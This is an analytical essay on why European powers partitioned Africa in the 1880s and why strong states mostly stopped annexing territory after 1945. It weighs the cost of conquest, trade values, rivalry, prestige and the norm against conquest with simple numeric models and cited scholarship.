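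Cardew had counted the revenue but badly underestimated the resistance that collecting it would provoke. A tax collector who enters every village gives people a much more immediate reason to fight than a customs post at the harbour does. To collect more tax, a governor might need more police, whose pay would use up part of the revenue. This is presumably one reason officials in southern Nigeria were content with customs duties for so long.

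Governments could also be too pessimistic, as Lord Salisbury was about Nyasaland. Britain took the country anyway and called it British Central Africa. British grants to the territory totalled £239,700 by March 1901, or about £34,000 a year, which the Treasury could easily afford.

### Cheap claims, costly control

A government could claim a territory without governing much of it. The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst, whose work Frankema discusses, calls African colonial rule "administration on the cheap". People lived so far apart in much of the continent that collecting tax from a remote district could cost more than it raised. African rulers had generally responded by controlling people more than land and leaving their borders vague. Europeans drew firm borders but relied on treaties with one another to protect those borders, and spent little on the frontier itself.

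By 1902 European powers had claimed almost all of Africa. They could afford to keep one another out, but not to control the whole continent. Even in 1937, Niger had only one French administrator for every 203,076 people, whatever the rules agreed at Berlin required.

The three-option model should therefore include a more limited kind of formal rule. In the original example, informal control was worth 30 to the state and full formal rule only 20. Suppose the state instead claims the territory, taxes the port and leaves the interior to its chiefs. It gains 75 instead of 100 but spends 35 instead of 80, which leaves 40. So the state annexes, even though full formal rule is still worth less than informal control and neither soldiers nor officials have become cheaper.

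If governments could always have chosen thin rule, though, falling costs cannot explain why they chose it in the 1880s and not in the 1850s. A threat from rivals could explain the timing, because it made exclusive claims more valuable.

### What could ministers have expected?

Some of the savings came too late to have caused the partition. France created its federations after most of the conquests, and indirect rule became an explicit British doctrine only after 1900, under Frederick Lugard, the first governor of Northern Nigeria. Britain formally introduced it in Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia) in 1929 and in Nyasaland in 1933. But Richens cites research showing that the formal change made little difference in either place. Officials had relied on chiefs even more in the early years, when there were fewer Europeans. Britain had also used customs duties, local troops and chartered companies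 in India before the doctrine existed, so a minister in the 1880s had good reason to believe that other people would pay for most of an African colony.

An optimistic forecast can produce a lasting colony even if costs never actually fall. In the model's original example, administration costs 50 a year. If a minister expects local taxes to cut that to 30, he values formal rule at 40 and annexes. When the taxes fail to appear, formal rule is worth only 20, less than informal control, but the state stays because the cost of the war is already sunk.

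If governments had chosen colonies mainly by whether they expected them to cover their own costs, they should have preferred places with plenty of trade to tax. Britain often did. Frankema and van Waijenburg describe it as favouring densely populated areas that already traded and were less organised to resist, while France took a great deal of dry land on the edge of the Sahara. They attribute the French choice partly to a plan for one vast territory joining Algeria to Senegal, which looks more like ambition than financial calculation. Britain's choice of Uganda is also an exception. Uganda had little trade to tax, yet Britain spent over £1.2 million on grants, and several million more on a railway, to hold a country it wanted mainly because the Nile runs through it.

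## Were European aims really constant?

Uganda cost the British Treasury far more than anyone could collect there in taxes, so ministers must have wanted something from the country besides revenue. The constant-aims explanation requires that Europeans already wanted such things before 1880 and that only their circumstances changed. The record mostly supports this for British ministers, although they had long wanted secure trade and safe sea routes more than land. Some French officials and merchants wanted a West African empire decades before France could conquer one cheaply. The evidence is much weaker for European voters and for Germany.

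Higher African prices and the arrival of rivals are alternatives to falling costs as explanations of the partition, but neither would mean that anyone's aims had changed. Aims might have changed if national pride drove the partition, or if having the new weapons made people want to conquer.

### Refusals on grounds of cost

The best evidence of a latent motive is a document in which an official wants some result but rejects annexation because of the expense. British officials and politicians recorded several refusals to annex, some of which are much better evidence than others.

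In 1865 a committee of MPs reviewed Britain's settlements on the West African coast. In the House of Commons' *Report from the Select Committee on Africa (Western Coast)*, the committee resolved that Britain could not leave wholly or at once. But it called it inexpedient to take on more territory or government or to sign new treaties of protection, and it wanted Africans to take over more and more of the administration so that Britain could eventually withdraw from everywhere except, probably, Sierra Leone.

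These MPs wanted less empire, so their report is poor evidence that they would have taken more at a lower price. The sums were also tiny. In an 1874 speech recorded in Hansard, an MP named Hanbury recalled that the Gold Coast government of 1865 had spent only £9,000 a year and raised half of that. If a shortfall of some £4,500 a year was enough to make withdrawal attractive, the committee can't have valued the place highly. Hanbury was arguing that Britain should now stay because conditions had changed so much in nine years. He thought the Gold Coast had gone from a bad bargain to a better one, which is a change in valuation and doesn't require a change in aims.

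A fourth resolution allowed special measures to run the settlements more efficiently and cheaply, which left some room for them to keep growing, as they did. A governor who wanted another stretch of coast could say he needed it to stop smuggling.

The Foreign Office's 1884 proposal to keep West African trade free while "yielding to others the territorial responsibilities" is better evidence, because it contains both a wish and an obstacle. Gallagher and Robinson quote it from a confidential paper, in which officials had no need to placate voters or missionaries. But the officials wanted trade. If Germany governed Cameroon and let British merchants sell there, they would have what they wanted, and cheaper rifles would have given them little reason to want more. The motive that cost held back was stronger in the east, where officials did care who governed.

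The request that Lord Salisbury refused over Nyasaland in 1888 was for less than annexation. Slave dealers had attacked Presbyterian missions near Lake Nyasa (now Lake Malawi). According to a question in Hansard that February, the African Lakes Company was ready to maintain an armed police force and put a gunboat on the lake if the government gave it a charter and some assistance. Hansard records that in July the Earl of Harrowby asked in the Lords what the government was doing to protect British commerce and missions in the region. Salisbury answered that helping the missions was "not our duty", and warned of tremendous sacrifices for a doubtful gain.

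That sentence mentions both a high cost and a low value, so we can't tell from it which decided the matter. A minister with no interest in Nyasaland might also have cited the expense because it sounded kinder than indifference. But other records suggest that the government had some interest. Parliament had voted £1,000 for a consulate at Nyasa in 1886, and Hansard for April 1888 mentions another £180 for consular buildings. In June 1889, according to Hansard, a Foreign Office minister told the Commons that the government had "no intention of surrendering any right" it had claimed there. The government seems to have wanted to keep its claim while spending as little as possible.

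Britain declared a protectorate over the country soon afterwards. By then Portugal had sent an armed expedition towards it, and Cecil Rhodes had offered to fund treaty-making with its rulers. The obstacle Salisbury named had shrunk, as the falling-cost explanation requires, but Portugal had emerged as a rival at almost the same time.

### Did Africa become worth more?

A given quantity of West African exports bought more and more European goods in the decades before the partition. To measure this, Frankema and colleagues compared the export prices of more than fifty African products with the prices of British manufactures. Wherever they could, they used the prices traders paid at African ports. This matters for palm oil, because its price on the coast followed the London price only loosely.

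| Growth per year, 1853–85 | French West Africa | British West Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Export prices | 1.67% | 0.83% |
| Import prices | −1.06% | −0.68% |
| Export volume | 2.23% | 3.14% |
| What exports could buy | 4.96% | 4.65% |

At these rates, the amount French West Africa could buy with its exports grew almost fivefold in thirty-two years, and the amount British West Africa could buy grew more than fourfold. West Africa's terms of trade, taking palm oil, gum and groundnuts together, peaked in 1884, more than twenty years after South Asia's.

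This boom is consistent with the French decision in the late 1870s to move inland. Trade in Europe was depressed at the time, while trade with West Africa was growing. Frankema and colleagues ask whether a railway into the interior would have been politically defensible if West Africa had mattered as little to French colonial trade as it did to British colonial trade. They admit this can't be tested formally, and they don't claim that trade alone explains the partition.

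Their figures also show that West Africa's share of the exports of French colonies fell from 13.0 percent in the 1860s to 9.4 percent in the 1870s, the decade of the decision, and then rose to 15.4 percent in the 1880s. The share fell partly because North Africa's was growing quickly. The 1870s figure may also be unrepresentative, since the yearbooks they cite for it begin only in 1878, just after a brief collapse in gum and groundnut prices. Still, a minister comparing colonies at the time would not have seen West Africa gaining on the others.

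A bigger difficulty is that most of the inland annexations came after the peak, when West African exports were losing value relative to imports. Rising prices can therefore help explain why France started, but not why everyone hurried later. In defence of the price explanation, ministers in 1879 had no way of knowing that the boom would end in 1884, and export volumes kept growing after it did. But the conquest itself hurt trade in French territory. Exports there fell much more than in British territory during the scramble, mainly because the French campaigns were so disruptive.

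Latin America's terms of trade also kept rising until 1895, though more slowly than West Africa's, but no European power annexed Argentina or Brazil. So higher prices led to annexation only where something else was also true, such as informal control being hard to maintain. *Rise and Fall of Empires in the Industrial Era*, a theoretical paper by the economists Bonfatti and Coşar (2022), models the link between trade and empire. In the model, an empire makes trade cheaper because an industrial country and its colonies share laws, institutions and a language. Industrialisation gives the two sides more to exchange, so lower trading costs become worth more, and empires form without any change in what people want.

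Coastal prices may also be the wrong thing to measure. The historians Ade Ajayi and Ralph Austen, whom Frankema and colleagues discuss, argued in 1972 that Europeans mainly wanted the trade of the large inland states on the savannah, not the palm-oil trade of southern Nigeria. They thought officials' beliefs about the inland trade came partly from legends about gold. If they were right, the relevant value is what officials believed that trade was worth, and no price series records it.

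### When a rival might close the door

In 1845 the British government refused to take a protectorate over some Pacific islands, but Lord Aberdeen, the foreign secretary, wrote that it would not "view with indifference" another power's doing so. His objection shows that he had an interest in the islands. He wanted them to stay open, and Britain did not need a protectorate for that while nobody threatened to close them.

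The three-option model can show how a threat changes the state's choice. In the original example, informal control is worth 30 to the state and formal rule 20, so the state does not annex. Suppose there is now an even chance that a rival will close the territory to the state's merchants, which would cut the value of informal control from 30 to 0. Informal control is then worth 15 on average, so formal rule, at 20, becomes the better choice. The state's aims, its army and the price of groundnuts have not changed. With these numbers, the state does better to annex once the chance of closure is greater than one in three.

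Rivalry and falling costs are harder to separate than they look here. If conquest were more expensive and formal rule were worth only 5, the chance of closure would have to exceed five in six before annexation made sense. Cheaper conquest therefore leads a government to annex at a lower risk of closure. It also makes the threat of closure more credible, because Britain had more reason to worry about a French column marching from Senegal once France could afford to send one. A fall in France's costs might lead Britain to annex territory even if Britain's own costs had not changed.

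In Zanzibar, for example, informal control lost its value in this way. The Sultan claimed authority over much of the East African mainland, and British influence over him, which the consul John Kirk had largely built up, gave Britain a say there without the expense of governing. Then Germany claimed large parts of the interior. In May 1889 a speaker in the House of Lords, reported in Hansard, complained that the Germans had forced the Sultan to sign concessions against his own interests. A German company was to run two-thirds of the coast nearest to Zanzibar, including the access to the British missions, and an English company was to run the rest. By then Britain's friendship with the Sultan was worth much less because he had much less to give. In 1890 Britain made Zanzibar itself a protectorate.

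The powers had tried to limit this kind of closure at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. They agreed on free trade throughout the Congo basin and free navigation on the Congo and the Niger. They also agreed that a state taking a new possession or protectorate on the African coast had to notify the others and to establish enough authority on the coasts it occupied to protect existing rights and free trade.

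These rules had opposite effects. A believable promise of free trade makes it less likely that a rival will close a territory to trade, which weakens the case for getting in first. A duty to establish real authority strengthens that case, because a government can no longer hold a coast cheaply with a flag and a treaty while it decides what to do. Neither rule explains much of the rush into the interior, because the duty applied only to coasts. The duty's wording also left out protectorates, so Gallagher and Robinson's claim that a protectorate carried a duty to administer after 1885 fits later practice better than the text agreed at Berlin. Despite the promise of free trade, Leopold's government in the Congo reserved most of the rubber and ivory for itself and its concession companies within a few years.

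Gartzke and Rohner treat closed colonial markets as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had held back. Suppose two powers get 30 each if neither annexes. If only one annexes and shuts the other out, it gets 40 and the other gets 0. If both annex, they get 20 each. A power therefore gains by annexing whether its rival stays out (40 instead of 30) or annexes too (20 instead of 0). So both annex and get 20 each, less than the 30 each would have had if neither had annexed.

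In this example each power gains by being the only one to annex. In the earlier example, a state that annexed alone got 20, less than the 30 it got from informal control. Two such states would both stay out if each trusted the other to do the same, and would both annex if they didn't. This affects what an agreement like Berlin's could have achieved, because a credible promise is enough to solve the problem of trust in the earlier example but not the prisoner's dilemma in this one.

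Britain was probably nearer to the problem of trust. By Bonfatti and Coşar's account the British Empire remained a free-trade area until 1932, so Britain got little from shutting others out. Countries with high tariffs had more to gain by annexing alone. The same paper mentions the historian David Fieldhouse's theory that governments raced to annex because they expected their rivals' colonies to be protectionist. Actual tariffs rose rather modestly, from a world average of 12 percent in 1865 to 17 percent in 1929, and Germany and the United States accounted for most of the increase. But a merchant on a particular river cared about the tariff there, and fear of a tariff was enough to start him lobbying. (He also had a good reason to exaggerate the danger, as rivals were one of the few arguments that moved the Treasury.)

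An earlier paper, *Trade and the Pattern of European Imperialism, 1492-2000* (Bonfatti 2013), uses a model of competition for colonial trade to explain why rivalry mattered so much more after 1880. Two industrial countries, here called Britain and France, sell manufactures to a possible colony in return for raw materials. Each of the three starts with 1 unit of raw materials, and the colony has no manufactures. All three divide their spending equally between the two goods, and a country's welfare is the square root of the product of the amounts it consumes of each. Annexation lets a country shut its rival out of the colony. The table shows two cases, ignoring the costs of war and annexation.

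| Manufactures (Britain, France) | Trade open to all | Britain annexes | France annexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | Britain 1.25, France 1.25 | Britain 1.30, France 1.22 | Britain 1.22, France 1.30 |
| 2 and 1 | Britain 1.50, France 1.00 | Britain 1.50, France 1.00 | Britain 1.41, France 1.06 |

When Britain and France are equally industrialised, each gains by annexing and loses if the other annexes first. When Britain is far ahead, it already supplies everything the colony imports, so it gains nothing by shutting France out. It would still lose if France annexed, so it has a reason to patrol the coast and warn others away. This is very close to Aberdeen's position in 1845. On Bonfatti's reading, Britain was the clear leader between about 1830 and 1880 and had little need to annex. Once Germany, France and others had industrialised, they could gain from having colonies, and Britain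 had to annex or be shut out.

Bonfatti's model is a serious competitor to the falling-cost explanation because it holds aims constant and does not require the cost of conquest to fall. However, it oversimplifies the history. Bonfatti says that Britain did not enlarge its directly governed empire much in those fifty years, but Britain annexed the Punjab, Sind, Oudh and Lower Burma in that time. The model also assumes that countries want colonies in order to control the colonies' trade policy. This fits India poorly, since the government there could raise a large revenue from taxes and monopolies.

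### Prestige, nationalism and Bismarck

Some historians think that Europeans in the 1880s cared more about empire than their parents had. The usual example is France's search for national grandeur after its defeat by Prussia. Faidherbe had already proposed a West African empire in the 1850s, so the defeat can't have created that aim, but it may well have determined whether politicians in Paris would vote money for it.

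Whether this counts as a change in aims depends on how we describe them. Suppose French politicians had always cared about their country's rank among the powers. Losing Alsace and Lorraine lowered that rank, and so did each new British colony. An African empire was one of the few ways left to raise it, so they valued the same land more highly than before, though their aim had not changed.

This defence is too easy to make, because an aim as broad as "national greatness" was constant from Louis XIV to de Gaulle, and no evidence could show otherwise. To be informative, the constant-aims explanation has to rest on an aim that a politician in 1860 might have lacked, such as building a railway from Senegal to the Niger or excluding other powers from the Nile. The explanation meets this standard for Faidherbe, but it may not for French voters in 1885, because we know little about what the previous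 generation thought about the Niger.

If Gallagher and Robinson are right, British leaders' aims changed little, but those of the people around them may have changed more. Salisbury raged at the "fanatics" who wanted expansion, so there were enough of them for a prime minister to notice. From 1888 he and his successors accepted the scramble as a painful necessity. If the enthusiasts' numbers were growing, then the public's aims were changing while the government's were not, and this made it politically harder for ministers to do nothing.

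Germany is the hardest case for the claim that aims were constant. Bismarck had opposed colonies for years before he claimed four large territories in 1884 and 1885. Hamburg merchants feared that other powers would shut them out, a quarrel with Britain suited his diplomacy, and there was an election in October 1884. The diplomat Friedrich von Holstein recorded him as saying that year that the whole colonial business was a sham, but that he needed it for the elections. If Bismarck meant it, his own aims were constant, because he wanted a friendly parliament both before and after 1884. But colonies could win votes only if many Germans wanted them, and very few had been asking for any ten years earlier, so the voters' aims would still have changed.

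Falling costs of conquest explain almost nothing in Germany's case. Germany had one of the best armies in the world when it beat France in 1871, but it took no colonies for the next thirteen years.

### Can means create motives?

In *The Tools of Empire*, Headrick treated technology as the means by which Europeans carried out ambitions they already had. He later went further, arguing that better technology itself tempts people to conquer. In *Imperialism and Technology* he compares conquest with putting men on the moon and keeping a body alive after brain death, which people also found hard to resist once they could do them. He thinks the temptation is greatest when a weaker society disappoints the stronger one, such as by practising another religion, threatening its neighbours or withholding valuable resources.

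He adds a second link, which he takes from the historian Michael Adas's *Machines as the Measure of Men* (1989). Europeans concluded from their technical lead that they were superior to non-white peoples in religion, culture and even biology. Someone who believes this can come to see conquest as a kindness or a duty. A steamboat on an African river would then have carried the soldiers and also given people who read about it at home a reason to think the soldiers ought to be there.

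If means create motives in this way, the constant-aims explanation fails. In the original example, formal rule is worth 100 and costs 80, while informal control is worth 30 after costs. Better rifles cut the cost of formal rule to 75. If aims stay constant, the state still doesn't annex, because formal rule is worth only 25 after costs. But if the rifles also make the public keener on empire, so that formal rule is now worth 106, its net value is 31 and the state annexes. A historian who had accurately measured everybody's wishes before the rifles arrived, and who knew exactly how much they would cut the cost of formal rule, would have wrongly predicted that the state wouldn't annex.

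European governments were trying to conquer places long before they had the new tools that made conquest cheaper. British troops seized Buenos Aires in 1806 and Java in 1811, and France invaded Algeria in 1830. The belief that Africans needed European rulers was also in print before British soldiers had breech-loaders, let alone Maxim guns. In October 1865 The Spectator attacked the West Africa Committee's advice, arguing that Africans were docile and too easily led, and that it would never be safe to abandon them to "European adventurers responsible to no government".

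This shows that the motives existed, but not how common or strong they were. Racial doctrines reached their height only after most of the tools had arrived, during the easiest victories. We would expect that order if Adas's argument is right, but also if conquerors were looking to justify their conquests after the fact, in which case the doctrines were more a result of annexation than a cause.

Technology could also have made colonies more valuable by increasing demand for raw materials. Headrick says industrialisation gave Western countries a strong demand for these materials as well as the means to take them. He also thinks competition among Western states, merchants and adventurers drove both invention and empire. In either case, weapons and the desire for territory would have grown together even if having better weapons had not made anyone want more territory. Periods of invention and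 expansion do coincide, which doesn't surprise Headrick, but this can't show that gaining the means to conquer creates the desire to do so.

European aims probably did expand to some extent as weapons improved, most of all among officers on the spot, who had the guns, wanted promotion and were far from Treasury oversight. But confidential papers in London show that in 1884 the Foreign Office proposed to let other powers have West Africa, even though it had better weapons at its disposal than ever before.

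### Tests for a latent motive

Arguments about latent motives easily become circular. A historian might infer from an annexation that the state had always wanted the territory, and from the delay that the cost had been too high. To avoid this, the historian needs evidence of the motive that does not depend on the annexation.

A recorded refusal is one kind of evidence, provided that it names an obstacle. We can then check whether the official, or his successors, acted once that obstacle shrank. The French plans for the interior do fairly well on this test, since the government returned to them soon after its army had better rifles. Nyasaland does less well, because the rival and the money arrived together. Refusals are also biased evidence, because historians look hardest for early plans in places that Europeans later took. Forgotten schemes for territory that nobody annexed are likely to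 be missing, although they would help to show how well such plans predicted annexation.

The order in which territories fell is another kind of evidence, because the explanations predict different orders.

| Explanation | Territories that should go first |
|---|---|
| Cheaper conquest | Those where the main obstacle shrank first, such as land along navigable rivers |
| Higher prices | Those exporting the goods that gained most value |
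| Rivals | Those nearest to another power's advance |
| Prestige | Large areas, whether or not they had much trade |
| Means creating motives | Those where the gap in weapons was widest, whatever they were worth |

Hopkins noted that Britain and France first secured the places where they already traded most, Britain in the Volta and Niger basins and France in Senegambia. The forts that France built to protect the gum and groundnut trades fit this pattern. It counts against prestige as the motive, and against the idea that the means of conquest created the motive, at least in the early stages. It doesn't separate the effect of prices from that of costs, because the valuable places were also cheap to reach. The gum-trade forts at Podor and Médine, for example, are both on the Senegal River, where steamers could supply them.

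Later choices of territory, such as the edge of the Sahara for France and Uganda for Britain, fit rivalry and prestige better than they fit prices. Gallagher and Robinson describe the annexers of tropical Africa as "scraping the bottom of the barrel", since British expansion had reached its most valuable targets long before. Constant aims and falling costs would produce roughly that order across the world, with the richest and easiest places taken first and the poor and difficult ones last. But almost any explanation in which governments prefer better territory would predict the same order.

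The most useful cases are states that had the tools for cheap conquest but did not annex, because such states should not exist if cheap conquest were enough to cause annexation. Britain had river steamers from the 1830s and the strongest navy in the world, yet it took little of the African interior before 1880. But it lacked breech-loaders for most of that time, so it is a weaker case than Germany between 1871 and 1884.

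Denmark sold its forts on the Gold Coast to Britain in 1850, and the Netherlands handed over its own in 1872, when breech-loaders were already in use. The Dutch had traded there for more than two centuries and could have bought the same guns as everybody else. But they were still willing to conquer territory elsewhere. In the same round of negotiations, Britain dropped its objections to Dutch expansion in Sumatra, and in 1873 the Netherlands invaded the sultanate of Aceh at the island's northern end, beginning a war that lasted for decades. Dutch conduct in Africa was therefore a misleading guide to Dutch aims in 1872.

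## Why did strong states mostly stop annexing territory after 1945?

By 1945 strong states had far better means of conquest than Kitchener did. They had aircraft, tanks and radio, and until 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. Yet they mostly gave up territory instead of annexing more. The United States gave the Philippines independence in 1946, Britain left India in 1947, and by the late 1970s Europeans governed very little of Africa. This suggests that easy conquest and a lasting wish for territory are not enough to cause annexation.

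Whether the decline in annexation after 1945 counts against the falling-cost explanation depends on why governments stopped. They could have kept the same aims but stopped because another part of the cost had risen, or because trade had become a better substitute for ruling territory. If they stopped because they had come to think conquest was wrong, their aims had changed.

### What stopped and what continued

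The conquest of whole countries declined most clearly. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, defines "state death" as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945 a state died every three years on average, although the world had only about a third as many states as now. Since 1945 very few states have absorbed another outright. North Vietnam took over the South in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a US-led coalition drove it out within seven months.

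Strong states kept invading other countries after 1945. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, Vietnam invaded Cambodia in 1978, and the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. Fazal points out that these invaders replaced governments but left borders almost unchanged.

Such invasions are hard to explain if states decide whether to annex territory based only on how hard it is to win the war. By the summer of 2003 the United States had already defeated the Iraqi army, so the only remaining burden of annexing Iraq would have been whatever followed the victory. It still preferred to set up an Iraqi government. The United States had fought a war to get informal control, in the sense used earlier for Victorian Britain.

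States also kept seizing small pieces of land. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, collected new data on attempted conquests and found that attempts to take part of a country remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid war, a tactic known as the fait accompli. They have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Hensel, Allison and Khanani (2006), in *Territorial Integrity Treaties, Uti Possidetis, and Armed Conflict over Territory*, likewise found that attempts were still numerous, although successful seizures had become much rarer.

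So some governments, or people within them, still wanted territory, but they had become much more careful about how much fighting it would take to get it.

### Fewer soldiers, each more expensive

In *Crude Calculations*, Coe and Markowitz (2021) explain the decline in annexation through productivity, which has two opposite effects on the cost of conquest. A more productive country needs fewer people and machines to defeat a given enemy. But each of them would also have produced more at home, so the opportunity cost of using each one is higher. Which effect is larger depends on whether the country's innovations have mostly improved its army or its civilian economy.

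The following numbers are invented, and they leave out capital to keep the sum simple.

| Case | Soldiers needed | Output lost per soldier, per year | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | $10,000 | $1.0 billion |
| Civilian output triples, soldiers become twice as effective | 50,000 | $30,000 | $1.5 billion |
| Civilian output doubles, soldiers become four times as effective | 25,000 | $20,000 | $0.5 billion |

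In the second case, conquest is easier for the army because it needs only half as many soldiers, but it is 50 percent more expensive for the country as a whole. In Gartzke and Rohner's model, too, the outcome depends on whether the means of conquest improve faster than productivity at home. Coe and Markowitz add evidence that productivity has been improving faster, as investment in innovation has gone mostly to civilian purposes since at least 1950.

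That evidence is suggestive at best, because armies often adopt civilian inventions. The river steamer, quinine and the telegraph all had civilian uses, so a historian who counted only weapons spending in 1850 would have missed three of the tools on Headrick's list. The actual cost of wars is a better test.

### Would seizing the Persian Gulf's oil have paid?

Coe and Markowitz therefore asked whether the United States in 2003 and Iraq in 1990, two very different countries, could each have profited from seizing the Persian Gulf's oil and gas reserves. They chose a very tempting target, since a conqueror can sell oil without much cooperation from the local population. They used the recorded costs of comparable wars to set upper and lower bounds on the cost of each conquest.

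They found that higher productivity on balance reduced the profits from conquest, enough to make it generally unprofitable for today's high-productivity states.

In the comparison, higher productivity reduced the number of people and machines needed for conquest, but it raised the opportunity cost of each one so much that the total opportunity cost rose.

Some of the difference in profit is due to distance, since Iraq borders Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, while the United States would have had to ship an army halfway round the world and keep it supplied. With only two countries to compare, we can't tell how much of the rest comes from productivity and how much from other differences, such as how each army treats its own soldiers and the people it occupies.

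The American war in Iraq is also an imperfect guide to what a war for oil would have cost. American troops there spent years training police, guarding elections and trying to stop a civil war. A conqueror interested only in the wells might have left the cities alone and spent less. But pipelines are easy to blow up, and Iraqis would have had good reason to do it after watching a foreign army take their country's main source of income. The benefit is uncertain too, because it depends on the oil price over decades.

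Iraq's lower productivity meant that Saddam Hussein gave up less output by using workers as soldiers, so he had less reason to hold back. But he could profit only by keeping what he took, and in 1991 Iraq lost Kuwait along with much of its army. The lost output had not been enough to deter him, so outside powers had to restrain him.

The country loses what a soldier would have produced in civilian work, but a government that conscripts him at low pay sees little of that loss in its budget. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and has since had to offer wages that compete with civilian jobs, so its government pays something closer to the true opportunity cost. A dictator with conscripts might ignore most of that cost.

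Britain and France had productive economies, but they could afford to conquer Africa partly because many of their soldiers were African. Taking a Senegalese rifleman away from his farm cost the French economy nothing. These powers therefore had a rich country's weapons, while the opportunity cost of many of their soldiers was as low as in a poor country. Using colonial soldiers became much harder after 1945, above all for Britain, which lost control of the Indian army when India became independent.

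### Good at battles, bad at occupation

Because soldiers were expensive, rich countries used fewer of them and gave each one more equipment. Gartzke and Rohner argue that this produced armies that are good at winning battles and poor at occupying territory. A tank crew can destroy another tank from two miles away, but their tank doesn't help them find out who in a village is hiding weapons. The gap between winning battles and controlling territory had appeared in the Sudan after Omdurman, but it was much larger in Iraq. American forces reached Baghdad in three weeks in 2003 and then fought insurgents for years.

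Occupation still takes a lot of people. Like other labor-intensive services, it becomes more expensive as wages rise, even if the work stays the same.

Nationalism also made inhabitants more willing to resist. Colonisers found it harder to recruit local elites, since a chief or clerk who served them now risked his reputation and sometimes his life. In Gartzke and Rohner's model, nationalism makes the colonised fight more effectively, and their refusal to cooperate may make the coloniser too ineffective for conquest to be worth any effort.

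Gartzke and Rohner doubt, though, that nationalism was the main cause of decolonisation. It had spread around the world by the 1930s, but the empires lasted another generation. States have also held on to places such as Chechnya against determined nationalist resistance when they cared enough. The two even suggest that the causation may partly run the other way, with local politicians taking up nationalism because they could see the colonisers were going to leave and wanted to be in charge afterwards.

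The delay is weaker evidence than they suggest. A nationalist movement can take decades to go from publishing newspapers to organising mass strikes and guerrilla war, and in the meantime the Second World War weakened the colonisers and armed many of the colonised. Nationalism and rising wages also multiply each other's effect on the cost of occupation. If resistance doubles the number of soldiers needed and each soldier costs twice as much, the occupation costs four times as much.

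Their model does offer a good explanation of why the empires collapsed so quickly. Colonising has a fixed cost, such as a colonial ministry and naval bases, which a state pays whether it has one colony or twenty. In the earlier example, conquest gains the coloniser 12.5 before the fixed cost. Suppose the fixed cost is 11.5, so that the empire is just worth having. If productivity at home rises by 10 percent and the other side's defence doesn't change, the gain falls to 10.9, which is below the fixed cost, and the coloniser does best to give up the whole empire at once. (If the other side also adjusts its defence, higher productivity can either raise or lower the gain.) Each colony that leaves also increases the share of the fixed cost that each remaining colony has to cover.

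### Was there less worth taking?

The value of conquest may have fallen too, though this is disputed. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, describes a common belief that an advanced country is no longer worth conquering because its people would resist and refuse to work properly. The political scientist Peter Liberman challenged this belief in 1996. He studied five occupations of industrial societies, including the Nazi occupation of Western Europe and the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, and concluded that a ruthless enough conqueror can suppress resistance and make a profit. On this view, modernisation makes conquest more tempting because richer societies offer more to take.

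Brooks objects that Liberman could study only countries that somebody had managed to occupy. France fell quickly in 1940, perhaps for some of the same reasons that the Germans found it easy to exploit. Britain might have been much harder to exploit, but it isn't in such a sample because it was too hard to conquer.

Liberman also disputes the Soviet case. One estimate put the cost of the Soviet empire at up to 3 percent of Soviet national product in 1980, with 64 percent of that spent in Eastern Europe. In 1988 a report that subsidies to the East European allies came to $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier. Liberman anticipated this objection and argued that the allies' own military spending was worth more than the subsidies, but his argument is less convincing because Moscow could not rely on the Polish or Hungarian army.

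Brooks bases his own argument on how advanced economies work, with firms that now spread production over several countries, depend on alliances with foreign firms, can invest abroad easily and earn more from knowledge. An invader who captures a factory may get only one stage of a production process, without the suppliers, designs or customers. The engineers can also leave, which makes their knowledge harder to seize than a copper mine. Because foreign investment is easier, a firm can often get what it wants in another country without its government ruling there.

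Brooks limits this argument to the most advanced countries, and most colonies were nothing like them. Groundnuts, rubber and copper are as easy to carry off as ever, and so is oil, which is why Coe and Markowitz chose to study the Persian Gulf. The explanation that such goods are easy to buy applies more widely. Under the three-option model, a state with reliable access to a country's exports compares annexation with trade, and for most of the period after 1945 trade was a very good option.

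### The norm against conquest

Many political scientists instead point to a norm against changing international borders by force. Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, traces how states came to accept this norm and links it to a marked decline in forcible border changes over the second half of the twentieth century. About 80 percent of territorial wars before 1945 ended with territory changing hands, compared with about 30 percent since.

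Fazal argues that the norm against conquest began to take hold when Woodrow Wilson proposed mutual guarantees of territorial integrity at the end of the First World War. By then the United States had finished expanding across the continent, so it had little to lose from the principle. The founders of the United Nations wrote the norm into its Charter in 1945, and newly independent states made similar commitments in the founding documents of their regional organisations.

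Whether a norm is compatible with constant aims depends on why states follow it. According to Fazal, some states have no territorial ambitions, some have absorbed the norm so deeply that they can't imagine breaking it, and others want a stable world or fear punishment. Absorbing the norm that deeply is a change in aims, but for a government that follows it out of fear of punishment, the norm is another cost of conquest. Such a government might annex its neighbour next year if it stopped expecting sanctions, and until then we couldn't distinguish it from one that thinks annexation is wrong.

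Altman's data are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the norm against taking territory by force. Such a norm should discourage small seizures as well as large ones, but seizures of small, nearly empty, undefended places did not decline. He concludes that the risk of war holds states back, and that conquest declined because war did. The usual argument is that war declined because conquest did. His findings fit the falling-cost explanation quite well, because states went on taking territory where doing so took little effort or risk.

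The punishment was also unreliable. The Jerusalem Center, an Israeli policy institute, published a summary of research which found that the United Nations condemned under a third of conquests after 1945, and that other states openly accepted about as many as they condemned. The institute has an interest in the subject, given Israel's own disputed territories. The sample is also skewed, because governments that expect severe punishment don't invade, so the conquests that happen are disproportionately ones that other states would tolerate. The coalition that freed Kuwait may have deterred several invasions, which would not appear in the data.

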